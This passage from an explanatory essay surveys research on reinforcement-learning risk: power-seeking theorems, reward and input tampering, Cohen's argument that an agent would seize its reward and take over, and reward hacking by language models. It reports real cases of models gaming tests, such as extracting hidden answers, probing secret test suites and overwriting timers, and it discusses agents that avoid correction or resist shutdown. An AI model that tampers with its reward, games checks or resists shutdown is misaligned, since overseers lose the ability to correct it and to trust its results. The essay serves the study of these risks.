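Here V\*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) is the return that the best policy for reward R achieves from state *s*. The formula subtracts the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent cannot affect, and averages over possible rewards. The factor in front turns a sum over time into a reward per step. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, state A has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

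Their general theorem compares two actions whose sets of possible long-run outcomes don't overlap. If one set contains a copy of the other, up to a relabelling of states, the action with the larger set tends to be optimal for agents that maximise average reward. The theorem applies most clearly to shutdown, since a terminal state leads nowhere else and most environments offer many alternatives. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of lasting outcomes open. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the usual score.

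Turner and colleagues proved this for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent fully observes. They expect, but have not proved, that the main conclusions carry over to learned policies and richer environments. They also conjecture that farsighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense takes power from others.

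The theorem covers the agent's choice at the fork but doesn't measure how much harm that choice does. An agent can keep its options open by declining to switch itself off, which may harm people very little, or by seizing a power station, which would harm them a great deal.

### Why the count is not a forecast

The most serious objection is that counting reward functions doesn't reveal which one designers will write. If they want the robot to shut itself down at the end of a shift, they can give state A the highest reward, and then going left is certainly optimal. Nobody chose the 18 rewards that favor going right. Turner and colleagues accept in a footnote that some of the reassigned rewards may be much more likely in practice than others. They reply that designers try to write good rewards, but may find it hard to write one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

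Real rewards can also depart from a neutral count in the opposite direction. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. For example, a company might reward an agent for keeping a server running because a running server usually helps its customers. The agent would then have a direct reason to resist the server being shut down, on top of any instrumental one.

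The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If B, C and D differ only in the position of a pebble, no plausible reward would distinguish them, and treating them as one state turns the 3-to-1 advantage of going right into an even split. Wide access probably opens up many outcomes that plausible rewards would distinguish, but the number in any real case is unclear.

Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it rules out every future in which the vase is intact. This tendency is an average over many rewards, some of which value an intact vase, so it doesn't protect the vase from an agent whose reward ignores vases.

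An action that gives an agent more power also isn't always more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, yet the one with more power is optimal only a third of the time. The same can happen when a traveller chooses between a long road to three towns and a short cut to two of them. Keeping all three towns available is worth more on average, but a traveller who knows which town is best should take the long road only if the short cut doesn't go there. If each town is equally likely to be best, that happens a third of the time.

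So the theorem gives a reason to suspect an unfamiliar reward, and a weaker reason to suspect one that designers have examined carefully. Russell's coffee robot example doesn't depend on counting. It requires only an ordinary reward, a convenient button, and an agent that finds the button and uses it whenever doing so helps.

### Two ways to tamper with a reward

The reward stays fixed in all of these examples, but an agent with access to the computer that calculates its reward, or to the people who supply feedback, might be able to change it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses when such an agent would have an incentive to do so.

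They distinguish between two forms:

- Reward function tampering changes the program that calculates the reward, or the feedback that people use to correct the program. An agent that installs its own update to the program, so that it always gives the maximum, is doing this.
- Input tampering changes the information that reaches the program. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at the destination and stops driving.

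The boat in CoastRunners did neither. It exploited a bad scoring rule, while the rule and the information about the targets stayed intact.

Their main illustration is a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, but the reward program starts with these values swapped. If the agent steps on the square where the user stands, the user corrects the program. Two other squares flip the values directly. With one diamond and two rocks on the grid, the correct program gives a reward of at most 1. An agent that sets both values to +1 can get 3 by pushing everything into the goal area.

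Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. They draw a causal diagram and check for a path of arrows from an action, through the reward program, to the reward. Without such a path, no increase in capability can create an incentive to tamper with the reward program. A path makes the incentive possible but doesn't guarantee it. For instance, an agent that already receives the maximum reward in every state gains nothing by tampering.

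### How the agent's design changes its incentives

A designer can remove some of these paths by changing how the agent uses the reward. Everitt and colleagues compare several designs on the same grid.

| Design | What the agent maximises | What it does on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The reward that the program will actually pay out | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
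| Current reward, taking later changes into account | Future states, scored by the present program | Leaves the values alone but avoids the user |
| Current reward, ignoring later changes | The same, planning as if the present program would always guide it | Neither avoids the user nor changes the values |
| Direct learning | The intended reward, inferred from what the user does | Goes to the user to learn what to collect, then collects diamonds |
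| Counterfactual reward | The reward the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds and collects them |

The agent that takes later changes into account shows how LeCun's plan of adding terms could fail. Its present program rewards it for collecting rocks, so it rates a future in which it collects diamonds as bad and gains by avoiding the person who would correct it. The agent in the next row has the same program but plans as though a correction would never change its behaviour, so it has no incentive to resist one.

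Even this design assumes that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions and that the reward depends only on the state of the world. If people could see the program, for example, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate. A practical drawback is that the agent considers only its present objective, so it may get into a position from which it can't achieve the next one.

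The last two designs leave the agent with an incentive to learn what the user wants. This is usually helpful, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user.

None of these changes prevents input tampering by itself. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and it maximises its reward by filling the view with them. One remedy is to make the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations, so that in principle it can be given only for behaviour that does the task. In practice, a reward that picks out exactly one course of action is about as hard to write as the behaviour itself. Another remedy is to score the agent's own model of where the diamonds are. A good model would keep track of the real diamonds behind the pictures, since the view may clear later, but the reward program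 has to interpret that model correctly.

So agents with the same starting reward, on the same grid, may tamper with it, protect it or accept a correction, depending on how they use the reward. This is good evidence against the claim that a capable reinforcement learner must tamper with its reward, but much weaker evidence that present agents won't, because Everitt and colleagues leave turning these principles into practical algorithms and testing them to later work. We also can't tell just by looking at a trained network which row of the table describes it.

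### What the reward refers to

Direct learning treats the user's actions as evidence about what the user wants, and the designer has to specify how the two are related. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, examine an agent that has to work out this relation for itself.

In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the problem with an imaginary magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. It removes the difficulty of specifying human values, since the number is always right. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as a reward. The agent then has to learn what produces high rewards, and two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

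- The reward is the number on the box.
- The reward is the number the camera reads.

While the camera has a clear view of the box, the two hypotheses make the same predictions. They predict different rewards if the agent puts a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens. The box would still show, say, 0.6, but the camera would read 1, and the agent would receive 1. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the idea that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. If somebody catches the agent with the card and blocks the reward, the agent can still conclude that its reward is whatever number reaches its computer.

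The experiment is worthwhile even if the agent thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose the agent gives that hypothesis a probability of 10% and has 1,000 steps left. If the hypothesis is true, the card adds 0.4 to the reward at every step, so the experiment's expected gain is about 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40. If the experiment takes one step, the agent gives up at most that step's reward, which cannot exceed 1. The experiment is therefore worthwhile as long as the probability is above 0.25%.

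The argument needs all of the following:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, so the camera hypothesis is among those it considers.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes paying a small cost now to learn something useful later.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis. In the example, a prior of 99.9% would be enough to make the experiment a bad bet.
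4. The experiment is cheap under both hypotheses. It would not be if, for instance, a single attempt led to permanent shutdown.
5. The agent's actions allow some way of securing control over the reward. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that this fails for a system with few permitted actions, but that internet access could open up many complex ones.
6. An advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents when winning is possible, so people who try to regain control are likely to lose.

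The danger comes from what the agent does after the card is over the lens, not from the card itself. Once the camera always reads 1, the agent can increase the expected reward only by making it less likely that somebody removes the card or that the equipment fails. If a disturbance would reduce the reward to zero, raising the chance of an undisturbed step from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only 0.0009 to the expected reward per step. But nothing else in the objective weighs against this gain, so the agent uses whatever energy and material it can get. The factory agent took its last step for the same reason.

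The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the resulting prediction that such an agent would outcompete people for resources like energy and leave them none for growing food. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner.

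Because the magic box is always right, this argument would apply even if the written reward omitted nothing. That makes it stronger than the argument from missing terms, but it also depends on much stronger assumptions about the agent. The early learners in dispute probably don't meet the first and last conditions. Whether pretrained models meet the third is uncertain. In the text they learned from, people mostly use numbers to refer to things in the world, which favours the box hypothesis. But the same text also contains plenty of discussion of machines that seize their rewards.

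Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, but have concerns about each. One is a myopic agent, which maximises only its next reward and so doesn't count the later rewards that a successful trial could bring. Another is an agent that imitates people, which wouldn't cover the lens unless people in its position would.

### Whether training produces an agent that pursues reward

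The standard agent on the grid and the agent with the card both choose actions because of the reward they expect. Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that deep reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents of this kind. He defined a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

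His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network directly to make successful actions more likely. In the simplest, called REINFORCE, the update after action *a* in state *s* is:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

Here θ is the network's parameters and α is the step size. The gradient gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action more likely, and the return G multiplies the change. The policy need not take the reward as an input. The reward determines which behaviour becomes more common, but this equation does not give the trained network a goal of obtaining reward.

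Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever computations led the robot to recognise, pick up and drop trash. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still won't have been rewarded for pressing it, so Turner sees no reason why it would start. He doesn't claim that a reward optimiser is impossible, and he agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise reward, would take control of its reward.

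One objection is that some learning algorithms provably converge to the best policy. Turner answers that those proofs depend on conditions real agents can't meet. A robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so real agents won't explore that way and may never try taking over the reward button.

Another objection is that training selects for high reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for everything that always accompanies high reward. If the only rewarded object is also the only red one, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making that their overriding aim.

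Lukas Finnveden, commenting on the essay, pointed to a weakness in this reply. Turner's argument works best when reward and task completion almost always coincide. If they often differ slightly, an agent that predicts what the human rater will score highly can nearly always earn slightly more reward than one that just does the task, so training would favour the agent that predicts the rater. Steve Byrnes thought that other features of training could outweigh a small difference in reward. He also described how an agent that came to favour the task early in training might deliberately avoid experiences that would change that preference.

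This disagreement depends on how accurate the reward is. An incomplete reward creates the small differences that Finnveden had in mind. The less accurately the reward measures the task, the more an agent can gain by attending to the measurement.

Turner limited his essay to methods that don't plan with an explicit model of the environment. That limit may matter less for general agents. *General agents need world models* (2025) proves that, in environments the agent fully observes, any agent that performs well enough on a diverse enough set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. A capable agent may therefore learn what leads to reward even if its training algorithm never builds a separate model, but the proof doesn't show that the agent uses this knowledge to pursue reward.

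If Turner is right, the prediction about the card fails for most trained agents, but the argument about the coffee robot still holds, because a robot that pursues clean floors can't clean them after somebody switches it off. Turner adds in a note, crediting Quintin Pope, that an AI would probably try to control its reward button anyway, to stop people from using it to change its values. The AI would be seeking power rather than reward, but the result might be much the same for the people who lost control of the button.

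### Reward hacking and the pursuit of reward

Language models have since provided many examples of reward hacking, which some readers took as proof that Turner was wrong. He disputed this in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. A model that writes the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but that doesn't show that it would interfere with the reward signal for its own sake. He pointed to an Anthropic experiment in which a model changed its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

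Turner nevertheless considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022. He had assumed that a network would develop other goals before it could represent reward. But a pretrained model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could from the start strengthen computations that aim at reward. He still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously turn a model into a reward optimiser.

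Several readers thought his distinction was less clear in practice. One said OpenAI's o3 model pursues task success in a sense that includes tampering with test code, and expected further training to produce agents that pursue something close to reward without caring about the number itself. Another mentioned a model that was supposed to speed up a program but overwrote the timer instead. Whether overwriting the timer counts as changing the reward or only its input depends on where one draws the boundary around the reward program, the same boundary that Everitt and colleagues rely on.

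One reader doubted that the difference would matter after training, since a deployed model usually has no reward signal to seize. Another replied that it would matter for models that keep learning after deployment.

The distinction also affects how much harm to expect. An agent that fakes a test result may leave behind a broken program or a corrupted file, but it has no further use for the test once it has passed, just as LeCun's robot has no further use for its own survival once it has delivered the coffee. An agent that pursues the reward signal itself has a reason to protect that signal for as long as the signal exists. Cohen and colleagues base their prediction of catastrophe on an open-ended need for resources, which only this second agent has.

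## How limits on computation and experience restrain a learner

The most alarming arguments so far depend on extraordinarily capable agents. A real learner has limited computing power, a limited number of attempts and little feedback on each. These limits may prevent it from learning seriously harmful strategies, even when those strategies would earn the most reward.

### The perfect planner

In 2000 Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the first action of the best plan it can make up to some final step *m*:

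$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\left(r_t+\cdots+r_m\right)\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_{1:m})=o_{1:m}r_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *o* and *r* are observations and rewards, U is a universal computer, and *q* is a program that reproduces the whole history given the agent's actions. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight.

No computer can evaluate this formula, because some programs never finish and no general method can identify which ones. Even without that problem, the planning would take too much computation. With 20 actions and ten possible observations at each step, looking 12 steps ahead means comparing about 4 × 10²⁷ possible futures.

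Hutter also described AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of up to *l* bits and gives each one at most *t* steps of computation per decision. Among the programs that provably don't overestimate their future reward, it follows the one with the highest estimate. Each decision takes time on the order of t × 2^l. With a limit of 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, there are roughly 10³⁰ programs to run. A computer that ran 10¹⁸ of them every second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action.

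In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Joel Veness and colleagues built a practical version of AIXI by replacing the set of all programs with a much smaller family of prediction trees and sampling possible futures instead of listing them. Their agent learned tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and several other small problems. The hardest was a version of Pac-Man in a 17-by-17 maze with four ghosts, four actions and 16 bits of observation per step. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

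AIXI and anything close to it are far beyond any computer, so nobody will cause a catastrophe by running them. But a strategy can work well enough to do harm without being the best one available. Chess programs, for example, easily beat the best human players, even though perfect chess is also far beyond any computer.

### Twelve steps in the right order

Limited experience may restrain a learner more than limited planning does. Suppose a harmful plan consists of 12 exact steps, with 20 possible actions at each and no reward until the end. A learner that acts at random completes the plan on average once in 20¹² attempts, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. At 1,000 attempts a second, that takes roughly 130,000 years.

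The learner gets no sign that the plan exists until it first succeeds. Under plain REINFORCE, an attempt that receives zero reward leaves the network unchanged, so the plan could be by far the best policy under the reward and still have no effect on training.

Each step removed from the plan divides the number of attempts needed to find it by 20. A three-step plan takes 8,000 attempts to find and a one-step plan takes 20, so an unskilled learner can easily cause simple damage by chance, such as deleting a folder. Taking lasting control of a power supply would presumably need many steps, so the argument that limited computation and experience restrain a learner is strongest for the worst harms.

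The calculation also depends on only one exact plan working, with no reward along the way. If the reward rose after each correct step, the learner could find the steps one at a time, in about 240 attempts altogether. CoastRunners gave rewards along the way, since every target in the lagoon earned points. And if a million different plans would work, random search would find one in about 47 days. Wide access adds plans that work, which shortens the search, but it also adds useless actions, which lengthen it. With 200 options at each step instead of 20, and still only one working plan, the average rises to about 4 × 10²⁷ attempts.

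### Settling into the task

People on AI forums have made an argument much like Turner's, using the example of a robot arm that writes prime numbers on a blackboard while a person presses a button to reward it. One contributor thought the leap from writing primes to the arm pressing the button itself was enormous.

Another expected realistic learners to get stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different one would do better. Suppose writing primes earns 10 points a minute and holding down the button would earn 60, but time spent reaching for the button earns nothing. Any small shift towards the button lowers the reward, so gradual training pushes the robot back to writing primes.

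Others in the same discussion answered that the arm might bump the button by accident. The algorithm would then raise its estimate of the value of that position and of the positions that lead to it, and the robot would return to the button. A learner that keeps exploring will probably touch everything within reach. On this view, the robot is safe only while the button is far away, and wide access brings many more buttons within reach.

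A local optimum can also be harmful, so getting stuck in one protects people only if the policy the learner is stuck on is harmless. The boat that circled in the lagoon may have been stuck in a local optimum, as the robot at its blackboard was.

### Loosemore's case against scaling

Loosemore, in *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, rejected the idea of a dangerous reinforcement learner. He accepted that reinforcement learning works for small control problems with a clear reward, but not that it could direct an entire intelligent system, where rewards are hard to identify and a course of action may last for years.

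One of Loosemore's examples is a student who lives in poverty through college and eventually gets a good job. The student has never tried this before, and the reward comes years too late to reinforce any particular choice, so something else, such as analysis or imagination, must explain the behaviour. According to Loosemore, psychologists who wanted to explain human thought by reinforcement kept adding mechanisms to the theory, until those mechanisms provided the whole explanation and reinforcement had become irrelevant.

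He thought machines would face the same limit, because their resource requirements grow exponentially. His half-joking scale starts with a hobbyist's circuit board for balancing a stick and a PC for flying a model helicopter. Go and Atari games take tens of thousands of processor cores. An artificial rat that can get by in the real world would take more than all the computing power on the planet, and learning to cook a meal would take a galactic cluster's worth.

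A commenter replied that a learner can predict a distant reward instead of waiting for it. The commenter cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which uses machine learning to discard most possible moves almost instantly and so examines only a few lines of play.

Loosemore overestimated the hardware that reinforcement learning would need. Developers now use it on existing hardware to train agents that do hours of programming work. His remark about extra machinery holds up better, because these agents get most of their knowledge from learning to predict human text, and reinforcement learning changes how they use it. But this doesn't make such agents a fiction, since a little reinforcement may be enough to redirect skills that a model already has.

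### How little a reward teaches

In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much information reinforcement learning provides. During pretraining, a language model predicts each token and then sees the correct one. Identifying one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Most tokens are partly predictable from the preceding text, so Ord estimates that each provides about 3 bits for most of training.

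A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit of information, and the model may write a lot before receiving it. Ord estimates that early reasoning models got less than one bit per 10,000 tokens when they trained on long chains of reasoning. For the longest software tasks, which may require a million tokens of output, he estimates less than one bit per million tokens.

Even one bit is a best case. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in the result is

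$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This equals 1 bit at p = 0.5 but 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. For a learner trying the 12-step plan at random, it is about 10⁻¹⁴ bits per attempt.

Ord cautions that these are upper limits, and that a model may learn less in both kinds of training. He also notes that designers can reward partial success, which may convey a few more bits, and that learning whether a task succeeded is usually more valuable than learning the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

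Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning has worked so well because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's early Atari agents became far better than people at individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Ord expects fewer unexpected abilities as developers put more of their effort into reinforcement learning. If he is right, a coding agent is less likely to pick up a dangerous skill unrelated to its training.

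Scaling reinforcement learning also seems to take a great deal of computation. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that developers need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning computation to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computation when it answers. The forum version, *How well does RL scale*, suggests that a gain like that from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning computation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that there is little data on this kind of scaling and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

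Whether the learner does harm depends a lot on what the model already knows. Choosing between skills takes far less information than learning a complicated one from scratch. Twenty bits are enough to single out one strategy from a million. At one bit per million tokens, that would take 20 million tokens, or about two millionths of the text that Anthropic lists for Claude Opus 5. Ord's figures are therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning alone won't produce a broadly capable agent, but weak evidence that it can't bring out a harmful strategy the model could already carry out.

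### Does long-range planning pay?

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022) that a planner gains less and less from extra computation as it looks further ahead, because the real world is noisy and chaotic. For instance, if small forecast errors double every week, a planner with 1,000 times more accurate information about the present can forecast only about ten weeks further ahead. Deep calculation works in chess because both players know the rules and can see the whole board.

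As evidence, they noted that chief executives, whose jobs involve long-range strategy, tend to score above average on cognitive tests but not exceptionally high. They also argued that people could use AI systems built for short tasks. An AI with long-term goals would then compete with people who had access to much the same short-term skills, and its only remaining advantage would be in long-range planning, where extra computation helps least.

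This is a good reason to doubt stories in which a machine plots ten years ahead, but many harmful policies don't need that much foresight. Russell's coffee robot only has to press one button, and the grid agent reduces outages as soon as it loosens a safety threshold.

### A learner that doesn't start from scratch

All the figures for the 12-step plan assume that the learner picks its actions blindly. A pretrained model has absorbed manuals, bug reports and accounts of break-ins, so it gives sensible actions a much higher probability than silly ones. This is the main reply to the argument from limited experience, and it changes the numbers enormously:

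| Chance of the right action at each step | Average attempts | Time at 1,000 a second | Time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (random choice) | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 130,000 years | 7.8 billion years |
| 0.1 | 1 trillion | 32 years | 1.9 million years |
| 0.3 | 1.9 million | 31 minutes | 3.6 years |
| 0.5 | 4,096 | 4 seconds | 2.8 days |
| 0.8 | 15 | Under a second | 15 minutes |

Raising the probability of each step from 0.05 to 0.3, a factor of six, makes the whole plan about two billion times more likely. Attempts that involve real websites or people are slow, so the last column is often more realistic for an agent with wide access. However, developers can run many copies at once, and a thousand copies would cut 3.6 years to 31 hours.

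The 0.3 is only an illustration, and a real model's chances will vary from step to step. If a model has a 90% chance of taking each of eleven steps and a one-in-a-million chance of taking the twelfth, the plan still takes about 3.2 million attempts. Safety training can have this effect by making one particular step, such as disabling a monitor, very unlikely.

However, few real plans require every step to succeed on the first try. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes much of the recent progress to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. If an agent with a 0.3 chance of success at each step can notice errors and try each step up to three times, its chance per step rises to about 0.66, and the plan takes roughly 155 attempts instead of 1.9 million.

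### How long a task agents can complete

The same 2025 paper introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a human expert takes, so an agent may finish a two-hour task much faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times experts on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length.

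Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the horizon grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024, about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

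A plan of 12 steps is no longer long for these agents, provided the steps resemble work they know. A time horizon doesn't count steps, but many hours of expert programming involve far more than a dozen actions that have to fit together.

METR's results also show an error in the table of attempts. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An average success rate near one half therefore doesn't mean that a second or third attempt will usually work, because an agent that lacks a necessary skill may fail a thousand times in a row.

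Some models have also used their skill to get around the tests. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret test suite, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depends heavily on how METR treats such runs. The cheating did no damage outside the tests, but it used strategies that a random search would almost never find.

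The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put the growth at about tenfold a year but predicted that it would slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of developers' computation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were still growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

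### The limits that remain

Agents do worse in real workplaces than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

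Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used companies' own data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project, and specialists who know it well may be up to ten times faster. But Naam finds gaps of more than thirtyfold between the companies' figures and those he extrapolates from benchmarks, so familiarity probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

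An agent that fails one time in five is a poor employee, but it could still do harm, because a harmful strategy may need to succeed only once. How much its failures protect people depends on what happens after each one. If an attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and each failure has a probability *d* of getting the agent shut down for good, the chance that it succeeds before being stopped is

$$P=\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,d}$$

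Suppose people catch one failure in a thousand and shut the agent down permanently when they do. An agent that needs 1.9 million attempts on average to succeed then has only about a 1 in 1,900 chance of ever succeeding. An agent that succeeds in 1% of its attempts has a 91% chance. To restrain this second agent, people would have to catch far more of its failures. If they caught one in ten, its chance would drop to about 9%.

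METR's tasks reveal little about how agents would perform in such unforgiving conditions. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that very few of the tasks punish mistakes and that none involve other agents. An agent that tried to take control of its reward from people who resisted would have to deal with those people and would be punished for its mistakes. Time horizons may therefore overstate how close current agents are to the takeover that Cohen and colleagues describe, even if they are a fair guide to how well an agent can break into a badly protected test.

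Judgement is another weak point. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Newsroom America also notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Long-range strategy has both problems, so these results fit Barak and Edelman's view, although they don't show that the weakness will last.

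Larger budgets don't yet make up for these limits. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six models, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run, tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. METR estimated the budget at which an agent and human workers would achieve the same improvement, and its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. Above that point, people gave better value for money. The best two models produced real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%, while two older ones made no real progress.

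## Damage done while a learner is still exploring

A learner with too little computation and experience to carry out long harmful plans can still break things. It may even break more than a skilled learner if it understands little about its surroundings. Its lack of skill protects people only if its mistakes do little damage or somebody can undo them.

### States with no way back

A trap is a state that permanently removes an agent's chance of doing well. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. An agent receives a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves to a state where it receives 0 forever, and no action lets it leave. In a second possible world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can find out only by acting, and its first action may be the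 one that traps it, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of the two worlds.

An untried action could lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor safely try it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or restarts after each attempt. These assumptions suit video games, where a crashed boat reappears in the next run. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed under these assumptions for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. Suppose an agent takes a random action 1% of the time, choosing among 20, and one of the 20 is fatal. Through exploration alone, it will take the fatal action after about 2,000 steps on average, and without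 a restart it cannot use what it learns from the mistake.

### An agent that tries everything

Two years before the argument about the magic box, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that a certain kind of thorough learner is doomed in a dangerous world. The learner is asymptotically optimal, which means that in any environment with computable probabilities, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. In the strong version of the definition,

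$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^*(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}(h_{<t})\right]=0\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

Here h<sub><t</sub> is everything that has happened before step *t*, V<sup>π</sup> is the expected future reward of the agent's policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and V\* is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same point. The weak version requires only that the average gap over time goes to zero. An agent stuck in a trap can satisfy both versions, because no policy could do better from there.

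The theorem assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum forever. Under that assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or reach a point after which it has no recurring, recognisable opportunity to cause it. The agent will therefore either destroy itself or lose such opportunities to do so. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can act widely can normally find some way to destroy itself. The theorem applies equally to damage to other people's property.

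The proof shows that such an agent must try everything again and again:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only five times, although opportunities keep coming up.
2. Imagine a second world that behaves exactly like the real one until the sixth attempt, after which every reward is the maximum.
3. The agent never makes a sixth attempt, so it sees the same things and acts the same way in both worlds.
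4. In the second world, it therefore misses out on heaven forever. The gap between its value and the best possible value never closes, so the agent wasn't asymptotically optimal after all.

The agent must therefore repeat every course of action without limit, including dangerous ones. If one of them has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts, and this chance approaches zero as the attempts continue.

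### Why ordinary learners escape the theorem

The theorem puts no time limit on the destruction it predicts, which could be billions of years away. It also doesn't cover most real learners, because they are not asymptotically optimal across all computable environments. For example, an agent that explores at random less and less often may never discover something that happens only very rarely.

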